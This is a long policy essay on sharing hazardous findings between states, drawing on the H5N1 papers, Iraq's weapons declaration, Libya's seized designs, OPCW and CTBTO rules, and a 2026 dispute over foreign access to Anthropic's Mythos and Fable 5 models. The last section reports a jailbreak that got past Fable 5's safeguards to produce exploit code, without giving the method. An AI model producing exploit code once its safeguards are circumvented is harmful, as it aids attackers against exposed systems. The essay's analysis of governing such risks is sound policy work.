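Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, told CIDRAP News that the heavy involvement of scientists and WHO's desire to protect its fragile agreement on sharing viruses seemed to tilt the meeting against restrictions. He called "How safe is safe enough?" a question of values for society that experts with an interest in the answer should not settle.

WHO's Keiji Fukuda described the meeting as a first step and said that later ones would consider the overall risks and benefits with wider participation. This reply was only partly convincing, because the group had already recommended full publication and no later meeting could reverse publication once it happened.

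The list of participants supports the complaint about numbers, since more than half worked in flu centres or virology laboratories. These participants were well placed to judge whether a colleague could fill the gaps in a redacted paper and which laboratories would use the details, but they were less obviously qualified to decide whether governments could build a secure channel. Nobody on the list came from a security service or an export control office.

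NSABB's members, by contrast, came from outside the small community of flu researchers, as Keim told senators, and in the autumn they had unanimously opposed full publication. Membership alone may not explain the two results, because the Geneva group also heard unpublished data and explanations that NSABB had not received. When NSABB heard them in March, most of its members changed their minds about publication too.

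### NSABB votes again

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their papers, and the US health department reconvened NSABB in a closed session on March 29 and 30. Members questioned both researchers and heard from flu specialists, public health officials, journal editors and security experts. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6, with no abstentions, to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper once the authors had made some scientific clarifications.

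Keim said the results differed because the laboratories had started with different viruses. Members considered Kawaoka's experiment less risky because his team had worked with a milder one.

The majority believed neither revised paper would allow dangerous misuse in the near future. They also thought the details could help officials track the virus and prepare vaccines. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would help an attacker immediately. They doubted it would help defenders soon, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in time and the virus might evolve differently in nature.

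The majority also worried that other countries would see the United States as withholding health information, and that this would damage cooperation on flu. A classified briefing strengthened that concern. Keim told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that many members left it believing that full publication would add little risk, while withholding the papers would probably have bad political consequences. He would not give details but said that some international agreements on flu were very fragile. Countries that supplied samples therefore probably influenced the result even though none had a vote.

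Board members could not examine the evidence behind the briefing, which was classified at a higher level than the briefing itself. They "pretty much had to take this assessment on faith", Keim said. An AI board would face the same difficulty if an intelligence service assured it that no hostile group could exploit the hospital finding. Its reviewers could not test a claim about an attacker's intentions the way they could test the altered model.

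On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the health secretary agreed with NSABB. The Dutch government was still conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22, according to Science News' *Designer Flu* (2012). Fouchier said the published paper contained all the original methods and results, as Infection Control Today reported in *Research Transmissibility H5N1 Influenza Finally Published*.

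### Osterholm's letter

One of the six dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper but not Fouchier's. On April 12 Osterholm wrote to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". A news site published the leaked letter the next day.

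*NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) summarises the complaints. CIDRAP News belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directed, but Maher independently reported the central charge in *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

Osterholm argued that the board had heard no disinterested expert on how easily less skilled people could repeat the experiments. The experts who addressed the question did similar research, so restrictions would affect them too. The board also hadn't heard from anyone doing frontline surveillance, who could have said whether the details would be useful there. He called the classified briefing incomplete and useless because it left out irresponsible scientists who might repeat the work without proper precautions. Osterholm did not allege a sinister motive, but thought officials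 had been looking for a way out of a difficult situation.

Patterson rejected the charge in a reply dated April 25. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that she called NSABB's own members experts, chosen to give impartial advice. She wrote that WHO's assistant director-general and a US Department of Agriculture official had represented surveillance. NIH had sent members a draft agenda on March 21, she said, and had no record of comments or suggested speakers from Osterholm. She added that many members had told her the security briefing was thorough and helpful.

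Keim conceded more than NIH did. He told senators that the witness list was probably biased, since the main speakers were the two researchers, who wanted their work published, and a third scientist who collaborated with them. He thought the board had coped well because its members were used to questioning other scientists' data, and they had questioned Fouchier for more than two hours.

Osterholm was therefore right about the witnesses, although no one can know whether other speakers would have changed any votes. Six members heard the same speakers and still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. It is more troubling that NIH had paid for both experiments and then organised their review. An AI board could avoid this by having its own staff prepare the agenda and letting any member call a witness. In the hospital case, a member who doubted that a redacted version was safe could then ask an engineer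 from outside the Japanese institute to try to reconstruct the method from it.

Although the letter was a complaint about procedure, its leak also revealed to the public that there was another hazardous finding, which Fouchier had described to the closed meeting but had not published. A board could reduce this danger by checking its members' dissents for such details and then publishing them promptly, so that nobody has to leak one to get it heard.

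### What the plan lacked

The American plan had no legal channel for sharing the details. The US health department could not order either journal to redact a paper. Under federal policy, results of basic research circulated freely unless the government classified them. Classification would have made it very difficult to share the details with foreign health officials, who were among those who most needed them.

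Export controls were no easier to use. As the Congressional Research Service explains, American rules exempt basic research that scientists ordinarily publish. But research loses this exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. The researchers may then need a licence to discuss their work even with a foreign colleague in the same laboratory. A government that introduced such reviews to share findings safely could have made sharing them harder.

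The plan also had no list of recipients. H5N1 had infected people in at least 15 countries, and the details might have been useful to surveillance laboratories, veterinary services and vaccine developers in many more. Somebody would have had to vet the recipients, admit new researchers later, and punish those who passed on what they read. The United States already registered scientists who handled certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service suggested this system as a possible model. But it covered access to the organisms, not papers about them.

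The Geneva group asked which organisation would govern access but found no answer. The United States had funded the research, and many applicants would be foreign. WHO depended on countries that might stop sending samples if it refused them access. The journals could not govern access either, and they later disagreed about whether anyone should. *Nature* announced that it would not redact key details or limit access to selected readers in future, while the editors of *Science* supported an international system.

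These events are evidence that governments cannot build such a system within two months of announcing it. They do not show that an existing system would fail, because nobody ever sent a restricted paper to an approved reader. NSABB drew this distinction in March, when it recommended publishing both papers but urged the government to develop a secure channel for later findings, which it expected "in the very near future".

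### Would an AI board do better?

An AI board could avoid some of these problems if states agreed on its rules before a finding arrived. A treaty could specify who decides whether a recipient needs a finding, and oblige members to change any export law that prevents them from sharing findings lawfully. The board could keep a list of cleared recipients and add to it as software suppliers and testing institutes changed. These terms would be hard to negotiate, but the talks could take years without leaving a particular hospital exposed.

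The hospital finding would also be easier to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Flu laboratories wanted to know which genetic changes to look for, and those were among the details NSABB wanted to hide. Most hospital technicians need only the repair and can install it without knowing how to alter the model, though attackers may still learn something by comparing the software before and after the repair.

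But redaction could fail for the same reason as in Geneva. If the change to the model relies on ordinary training methods, skilled engineers might be able to find it from just a public statement that a cheap change exists. The board would do better to publish the repair without mentioning the altered model, at least until most hospitals had installed the repair.

Late review would probably be a worse problem for AI than it was for the bird flu papers. Fouchier had described his work at a scientific conference in September 2011, before NSABB saw the paper, and Keim told senators that review should begin much earlier in a project. The two journals did agree to wait, which gave governments several months for debate. But AI researchers can post a paper and working code online without an editor's approval. A board that relied on publishers to hold back findings would often hear of them too late,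 so it would need agreements with the laboratories.

Poorer states would also have less influence over an AI board. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks had virus samples that American and Dutch scientists could not easily obtain elsewhere, and officials in Washington worried about losing access to them. In the hospital case, the Japanese institute could download the Chinese model and find the weakness without Zambia's help. If the board then withheld a warning, Zambia would have nothing comparable to withhold in return, so the board's rules would have to include Zambia's right to be warned from the start.

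## How access has been divided among states

Even if Zambia had a right to be warned, a need-to-know review board would still have to decide how much to tell it and how soon. The board could send Zambia's health ministry anything from a one-line notice to the full method of attack. International organisations have faced similar choices over Iraq's weapons programmes, Libya's bomb designs, chemical industry data and signals from possible nuclear tests, and have divided access in very different ways.

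### Five tiers

| What the state receives | What it can do | What it could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Full details | Reproduce the change to the model, test a repair, or carry out the attack | Everything |
| Supervised reading, with no copies | Check the board's reasoning and question its experts | Whatever a skilled reader can remember |
| Restricted version | Judge how serious the danger is and look for signs of an attack | What kind of detail is missing, and roughly where |
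| Defensive instructions only | Install the repair | Which software is weak, and perhaps how |
| Warning only | Alert staff, disconnect equipment, prepare for a repair | That a weakness exists, and in what sort of system |

Learning more about a hazard does not always make a state safer. A Zambian official who had read the full file in a locked room but had no fix to take home could do little with the knowledge.

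Supervised reading suits long secrets, because nobody can memorise thousands of pages of engineering data in an afternoon. But an easy change to a model might fit in a paragraph, and an engineer who reads that paragraph once effectively knows how to make the change. For the hospital finding, a reading room could hold the test results and the evidence that the repair works, but not the method.

A board that releases a restricted version has to decide whether to show its cuts. Blacked-out passages reveal where the dangerous material was and how long it ran. Closing up the gaps hides this, but readers may then blame the finder for the omissions. If the board cuts different passages for different states, two of them can compare copies and fill some of the gaps. Each more restricted version should therefore contain only material that is also in the less restricted ones, so that pooled copies reveal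 nothing beyond the fullest one.

A supplier can make it harder for attackers to learn from a repair by including it in a routine update without comment, but hospitals may then put off installing it. A warning without details reveals the least, but it means asking a ministry to switch off working equipment without knowing why.

### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

In November 2002 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give a complete account of its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Iraq submitted it on December 7. The declaration had 11,807 pages, plus 352 pages of supplements and some computer disks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. About 2,100 pages concerned nuclear work and went to the IAEA in Vienna. The rest went to the UN inspectorate, UNMOVIC, in New York.

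On December 6, 2002, the Security Council decided that the inspectors would screen Iraq's weapons declaration for anything that might help others build weapons. The United Nations' *December 6 Press Statement by Security Council President* (2002) added that the document would not be available until they had finished. Two days later, the Council's president for the month, Colombia's ambassador Alfonso Valdivieso, granted immediate access to "those members with the expertise to assess the risks of proliferation", according to the United Nations' *Press Statement on Iraq by Security Council President* (2002). In practice this meant the five permanent members.

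Preston (2002) reported in the *New York Times* that the change came about because the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, and national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, did not want to wait the seven to ten days that screening would have taken. Powell telephoned Colombian officials over the weekend, days after he had visited their country and promised them much more American military aid. A Colombian diplomat conceded that agreeing to the American plan was a "political decision". American diplomats then sent the declaration home and had it copied for Britain, France, Russia and China.

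American officials argued that the permanent five would learn nothing dangerous from the text, since they already had nuclear weapons, and could help the inspectors find the sensitive passages. The other official reason was that the ten elected members had all signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons, which restricted the weapons information they could receive.

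This reasoning fitted the nuclear volumes much better than the others. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons forbid them to the permanent five just as they do to Norway, so the five had no special legal claim to read about Iraq's methods. The rule also treated Syria the same as Ireland and Norway. Syria, the loudest critic among the ten, had a secret chemical weapons programme, which it admitted in 2013, so there were good grounds for keeping Iraqi methods from it that did not apply to the other two.

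#### What the editors removed

UNMOVIC and the IAEA each edited their own part of Iraq's declaration. The IAEA described its editing as minimal. Its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"* lists three kinds of material it cut: information about weapons technology, descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop it or to make fissile material, and anything that would serve as a "shopping list" of sensitive equipment or a guide to buying it.

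The inspectors also removed the names of foreign companies that had supplied Iraq. UNMOVIC's head, Hans Blix, explained that suppliers would stop giving inspectors information if they were named, and that some had sold ordinary equipment without knowing its purpose. Council members had another motive, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*, because the names might embarrass companies in their own countries. Blix asked the five permanent members to advise on sensitive passages before he prepared the edited text, according to a transcript in Scoop's *Initial analysis of Iraqi declaration next week* (2002). Governments with an interest in what the text revealed therefore advised on what the Council's other ten members could read.

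The ten received their copies late on December 17. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported 3,500 pages on chemical, biological and missile work and 2,000 on nuclear work, whereas the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (2002) reported 3,000 pages in all. Both totals are less than half the length of the original, but the difference doesn't show how much was censored. Blix had said the edited version would cover the main part of the declaration, about 3,000 pages, so much of the missing text may have been supporting material. The nuclear volumes lost at most about a sixth of their pages.

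Whoever blacked out the missile section had apparently rushed, and a diplomat could still read the names of some West German and Swiss companies. Paterson (2002) reported in *Leaked Report Says German and US Firms Supplied Arms to Saddam* that, on the day the ten received their copies, the Berlin newspaper *Die Tageszeitung* said it had seen the original, including a list of 150 foreign companies, which would mean it had seen a fuller text than the Norwegian government had.

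#### The protests

Norway's foreign minister, Jan Petersen, objected to Norway being treated as a "second-class country", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Syria formally dissociated itself from the president's decision, according to the Colombian ambassador's account of the month's work (Giraldo, 2003, *Letter dated 20 January 2003 from the Permanent Representative of Colombia*). Most of the other elected members accepted the decision, some very reluctantly.

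The UN's Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, at first declined to criticise the decision. The Irish Times' *Annan unhappy with handling of Iraq dossier* reports that after lunch with Council members on December 10, he said their consensus was that the decision was fine in substance, but "the approach, style and the form was wrong". The ten had settled on one rule on Friday and learned of a different one by Monday. They might have accepted the same two tiers if the Council had agreed on them openly.

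More seriously, the Council needed to judge whether Iraq had left anything out, and an edited copy is a poor basis for that. One diplomat complained that the gaps seemed to have been made by the inspectors and the permanent five, "not by Iraq". British intelligence had its own analysis by December 18, the date of the Joint Intelligence Committee's *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002). When the Council met on December 19, some states with the full text gave their assessments, while others were still working through copies they had received two days earlier. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reports that Syria's ambassador attended but did not take part because, he said, the elected members could not evaluate a declaration they had not received in full.

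A review board that lets delegates vote on an expert assessment would face the same difficulty. The board could reduce it by marking every cut in the restricted version and giving a reason for each, so that delegates could tell a gap in the evidence from a deletion. The permanent five also had about a week's head start, which was unrelated to keeping weapons recipes secret, so the board should release the versions for all tiers on the same day.

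In January 2003 five new elected members joined the Council, and Valdivieso said they too would get edited copies. One was Pakistan, which had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 but never joined the NPT. If access had really depended on capability, Pakistan would have had as good a claim as France to the nuclear volumes. Its exclusion was fortunate, because the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was then supplying Libya's secret nuclear programme.

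### Libya's bomb designs

Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme on December 19, 2003. Its purchases from A. Q. Khan's network had included documents on how to design and make a nuclear weapon, which arrived in late 2001 or early 2002, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008). The Agency had to find out where the documents came from and whether Libya had used them. But it recruits inspectors from all over the world, and most of their countries have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

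Under the NPT, states with nuclear weapons may not help other states to make them, and states without them may not seek or receive such help. The treaty does not mention inspectors who read captured drawings, but an American inspector who explained the drawings to a Brazilian colleague might come close to giving the forbidden help.

In response, the IAEA sealed the drawings. By most accounts, only a few inspectors, all from states that already had nuclear weapons, studied them closely. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director-general, described a broader division of labour in which the IAEA verified what Libya had while Britain and the United States moved sensitive items out of the country. In January 2004 an American military aircraft took about 55,000 pounds of material, including centrifuge parts and weapons-related documents, to Tennessee, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists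 (2014).

In September 2008 the bomb designs were still outside Libya under IAEA seal. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, though it does not prevent them from doing so. It let a government keep the documents in a secure building without the IAEA having to rely only on that government's word that they had not been opened. A review board that had to store a finding in a member's laboratory could use the same method, but for a computer file the seal would have to be an access log that the host could not alter.

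Investigators also traced the documents without spreading the weapon design. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) explains that the Agency had specialists examine the documents to establish when they were printed and where the paper came from, which did not require understanding the design. By 2008 this work, together with interviews and information from Pakistan, had revealed the likely origin of most of the sensitive contents and the route they took to Libya. The IAEA's Board of Governors, most of whose members had no nuclear weapons, received these conclusions but not the drawings.

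Governors had less reason to feel cheated than the ten elected members of the Security Council. The governors had to judge whether Libya had used the designs, which depended more on its workshops and staff than on the drawings. The inspectors visited military research institutes, assessed Libya's industry and concluded that it could not make the components. Similarly, in the hospital case, the board's delegates could use hospital records to judge whether attackers had begun using the method, without knowing what the method was.

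However, the seal protected only one set of documents. The IAEA found that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, existed in electronic form, and that a "substantial amount" of what was needed to make a weapon had been available to the network's members. Some of their documents were more up to date than a related document that inspectors had found in Iran.

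Switzerland, a state without nuclear weapons, obtained some of these files when its police investigated the Tinners, a family of engineers accused of working for Khan. In November 2007 the Swiss government ordered the files destroyed, citing its duties under the NPT and the danger that the designs would reach others. The IAEA supervised the destruction, and prosecutors lost evidence as a result. A review board would sometimes face the same choice between destroying dangerous information and keeping it as evidence, since a state that deletes its copy of the hospital method can't later use it to prove who carried out an attack.

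### The OPCW's secrecy grades

The OPCW grades each piece of information rather than dividing states into a nuclear-armed class and the rest. The three grades, from least to most sensitive, are Restricted, Protected and Highly Protected (OPCW, 2008). The grade depends on how much damage disclosure could do to a state, a company, a person or the organisation, and how much advantage it could give the recipient.

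An annex to the Chemical Weapons Convention sets the rules for sharing information. All member states routinely receive the declarations and general inspection results they need to be confident that others are complying. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons see confidential material only if their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed only for inspecting a particular plant may stay locked up there, where inspectors can read them under supervision but not take copies.

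The annex permits release in three situations. The member states' conference or the executive council may approve publishing general information about how the treaty is working. The organisation may release any information with the express consent of the state it concerns. It may also release confidential material through procedures that limit the release strictly to what the treaty requires. OPCW (2017) provides guidelines for these procedures.

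These rules would need two changes before they could govern the hospital finding. The consent rule was written for information that refers to one state, but this finding is about a Chinese model, comes from a Japanese laboratory and concerns Zambian hospitals. If the board needed the consent of all three states, each would have a veto. The two grading factors also leave out the harm that secrecy does. This makes sense for a company's production secrets, since not knowing them rarely harms other countries. But the board would also have to consider what might happen to a state that did not receive the hospital finding.

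Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every party the right to take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information on protection against chemical weapons, and the OPCW maintains a data bank on the subject. A state can thus learn how to treat nerve agent victims without learning how a particular factory makes the agent's ingredients. A review board could likewise give every state a right to defensive instructions and decide case by case who could see anything more.

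Disputes over breaches go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 members, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. States nominate the members, and the conference of member states appoints them. The commission considers cases in which a state claims that the organisation or another state has mishandled its secrets, and the conference approved the commission's latest operating procedures in November 2022, according to the OPCW's *Confidentiality Commission* page. Because the commission deals with wrongly released information, a Zambian complaint that the board had wrongly withheld a warning would need a different procedure.

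### Equal access under the test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not done so, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. A preparatory commission in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs the treaty's global monitoring network of about 300 stations and laboratories, which detect vibrations in the ground and the sea, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles.

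Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty entitles states to "equal, open, convenient and timely access to all stored data", and the CTBTO already gives every signatory access on that basis. Each government can name users who receive both the raw signals and the bulletins that analysts in Vienna compile from them. The analysts screen out events that look natural, but the treaty leaves it to the states to judge whether an event was a nuclear test.

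Zambia can therefore check an American claim about a suspected test against the same recordings the Americans have, which none of the elected ten could do with the Iraqi text. But many governments have few specialists who can interpret a seismic trace, so they can make less use of the data. The CTBTO trains analysts and donates equipment to narrow this gap. A review board that sent every health ministry the same technical file would have to provide similar help.

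Equal access also depends on every host continuing to send data. After an explosion at a Russian missile test site in August 2019, several Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped transmitting for a time. All the other signatories lost the same data at the same time, and the sharing rule could not prevent this. If a board promised to share every finding equally, some governments might report fewer findings to it.

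The test ban data are easier to share than a hazardous finding because a recording of an explosion does not teach anyone how to cause one. In the hospital finding, the list of signs that an attack is under way is most like the test ban data. The board could give that list to all states at once, and each state's reports of attacks would help the others.

The CTBTO also supplies some data based on who is exposed to a hazard. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, its members agreed to let tsunami warning centres receive signals directly from monitoring stations, because the centres needed them within minutes. A centre had to show only that people on its coasts were in danger and that it could pass on a warning, not that it could interpret every kind of monitoring data.

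### Rules for sorting recipients

Legal status is the most predictable basis for assigning states to tiers, and it leaves little room for dispute when a finding arrives. The NPT already provided a division in the cases of Iraq and Libya, because it recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a device before 1967. No treaty specifies which states may know how to make an AI model dangerous. A board's founders could create such a division, but it would probably reflect which countries led in AI when the board was founded.

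Choosing states by capability has a better practical justification, since a state that can test a repair has a use for the full file. The American argument in 2002 was instead that telling the permanent five was safe because they already knew the secrets. For the hospital method, that would be true only of states whose laboratories had found the same change. Other capable states would learn something new from the file and would be the best able to use it in an attack.

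Sharing findings with allies is quick because governments can use their existing agreements for exchanging classified material. But it can give a finding to an ally with no affected hospitals and withhold it from a rival with thousands. Sorting by nationality came up again in 2026, in the dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

A state's security record, meaning how well it has kept earlier secrets, bears directly on the risk of a leak, but it can mislead. The US National Security Agency is among the best-protected organisations in the world, yet in April 2017 an unknown group published a tool the agency had developed for breaking into Windows computers. A month later the WannaCry attack used that tool and disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Assessments of a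 state's record should also count misuse of access, because the American agencies that spied through the UN's inspectors in Iraq kept their secrets quite well while exploiting their access.

Finally, dividing access by exposure gives priority to the states that would suffer most. But the most exposed states may also be the least secure. For example, a government whose health ministry can't afford to replace old hospital computers may also be unable to afford to protect its own computers.

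### Opposite lists for the hospital finding

In an invented example, the affected software runs in 1,000 hospitals across five states, and the board can give the full method to only two of those states.

| State | Exposed hospitals | Chance that it leaks the method within three months |
|---|---:|---:|
| A | 40 | 0.5% |
| B | 60 | 1% |
| C | 150 | 3% |
| D | 300 | 8% |
| E | 450 | 15% |

If the board chose states by security record, it would pick A and B. The chance that at least one of them leaks would be about 1.5 per cent, assuming that states leak independently, but they have only 100 of the 1,000 hospitals. If the board chose by exposure, it would pick D and E, which have 750 of the hospitals, but the chance of a leak would be about 22 per cent. A compromise that combined the two scores might pick C, which is neither very secure nor badly exposed.

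The choice is this stark only if a state needs the method to protect itself. If defensive instructions would let D and E repair 90 per cent of their 750 hospitals, or 675, and the method would let them repair all 750, then sharing the method protects 75 more hospitals but carries a 22 per cent chance of a leak. If an unrepaired hospital counts the same as one that a leak exposes, the expected harm exceeds the benefit whenever a leak would expose more than about 340 unrepaired hospitals. Early on, when almost none of the 1,000 hospitals have been repaired, the board should clearly send D and E only the instructions. Near the end, when most have been repaired, sharing the method could be the better choice.

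A board could therefore use different rules for different tiers. It would use exposure to decide which states receive repair instructions first and which get help installing the repairs. To read the method, a state would have to show both the capability to test a repair and a security record that proved it could keep a secret. Under these rules Japan would keep its full file, a few other institutes would get one, and Zambia would be near the top of the list for repairs.

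Zambia would still be badly served if the standard repair did not work on its machines. Its hospitals may run old versions of the software, or equipment that staff cannot switch off, and an engineer who doesn't understand the attack may be unable to devise another defence. The board could ask Zambia for a copy of its hospital software and have the board's own engineers adapt the repair, without sending Zambia the attack method. But the board would then hold a detailed description of Zambia's weakest systems, and would have to keep it from its own members as carefully as it kept the method from Zambia.

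## Foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026

In 2026 the American company Anthropic, and then the US government, decided which countries could use Claude Mythos, Anthropic's series of AI models that are unusually good at breaking into computers. No international board took part. These decisions were easier to reverse than a decision to share a research finding. Customers use Mythos over the internet, so Anthropic can monitor what they do and switch the model off, and the US government imposed a ban on Mythos and withdrew it within three weeks. A board choosing who should receive the hospital finding would get only one chance, because it could not take the finding back from someone who had read it.

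Sharing access to Mythos involves the same choice between recipients as sharing hazardous findings, because the models can help technicians find and repair weaknesses or help attackers find them first. The report that started the dispute described how to get around a model's safeguards, and US officials treated it as a hazardous finding.

### Anthropic's first list

In April Anthropic announced that Mythos had hacking abilities that threatened security worldwide. The company gave a preview version to a small group of mainly American companies so that they could repair their software before a wider release, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that this programme, Project Glasswing, had about 200 members by June, including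 the US government.

Britain got early access to the Mythos preview, which its AI Security Institute tested in April. The preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The European Commission spent weeks asking for access without success. This may be because AI companies hesitate to show models to a body that regulates them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this reluctance towards the EU's AI Office.

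By June 1 Anthropic had decided to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). A source told Agence Europe that the two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would secure its access. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) notes that Canada's government received access the same month.

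On June 9 Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. It sold Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 thus worked much like a restricted version of a finding, since everyone got most of the benefits without the most dangerous abilities.

### The directive of June 12

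Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control aimed at particular AI models rather than at chips.

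The shutdown ended public access to Fable 5, the model with the strongest safeguards. Yet some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, kept the older Mythos Preview, which had already found thousands of software vulnerabilities.

#### The government's reasons

Officials gave several reasons. Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which was based on a copy of the letter. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos by getting around its safeguards. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security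 agencies had strengthened their own defences.

Each reason would justify a different restriction. A jailbreak would justify stopping all users, including Americans, until Anthropic had repaired the safeguards. Fear of Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not by itself explain a ban on British or Canadian defenders, although officials could reply that a hostile service might work through a person or company in an allied country. The need for time to strengthen American systems would justify a head start, but other countries' systems needed strengthening too, and the ban took away a tool for doing it.

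#### Anthropic's objections

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said this had revealed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent and fair process that was set out in law and based on technical facts.

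After more than two weeks of work with officials, Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had written the earlier report. In one case, they had also got Fable 5 to produce code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic said that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

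Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in minimising the problem, but other companies could check its claim by running the same test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A ban on Fable 5 could not keep from China an ability that a Chinese model already had, which is the strongest point in their favour. But this does not settle whether Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, needed a restriction.

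It is also unclear whether Anthropic ignored a warning. The official who spoke to Axios said the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 beforehand. Both accounts could be true if different officials gave the company different answers, which would be a poor way to run such a system.

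### What allied governments asked for

Prime Minister Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend asking the White House to exempt Britain. A source close to President Trump told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that US officials indicated they were more likely to relax the ban for everyone than for one country.

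Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the ban had direct implications for defence because drones and cybersecurity now depended on the most capable models, and called Britain's own AI capability the central issue for its security. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned that it is dangerous for critical systems to depend on one provider. Few organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been public for only three days, but the same order could have covered a model that organisations had used for years.

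The European Commission said the US export controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Its spokesman Thomas Regnier also called the episode further evidence that Europe needed more technology of its own.

Several reports said that ENISA lost its access to Mythos. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA with NATO among the bodies cut off without notice. ENISA more likely lost an offer of access than a working account, because a source at the agency had said in early June that access was not yet confirmed. The loss still mattered because the Commission had spent weeks persuading Anthropic, and by June 25 it was negotiating with the White House instead.

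On June 15, at a dinner during the G7 summit in France, representatives of several member countries suggested a "trusted partners" scheme to Lutnick. It would have let allied countries, or selected companies in them, use the most advanced American models. The representatives argued that this would help allies defend themselves against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that the talks were exploratory and ended without agreement.

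A scheme limited to G7 countries could have included Japan, but it would have excluded India and China, which together have about a third of the world's people. It would also have excluded Zambia, however many of its hospitals ran vulnerable software. The allies were asking Washington to give more countries access, but under their proposal access would still have depended on trust rather than exposure to attack.

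### How access came back

On June 26 the US government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, while foreign organisations had to wait. A source told Reuters that more than 100 companies and institutions qualified, including many of the largest American firms (South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*, 2026).

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocked ordinary users' harmless coding requests more often.

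Foreign access to Mythos 5 did not return immediately when the legal ban ended. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on when to admit more Glasswing partners, including those abroad. Britain's institute was testing Mythos 5 by July. ENISA had to wait longer, and on September 10 Regnier confirmed that it had received the model and begun testing, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

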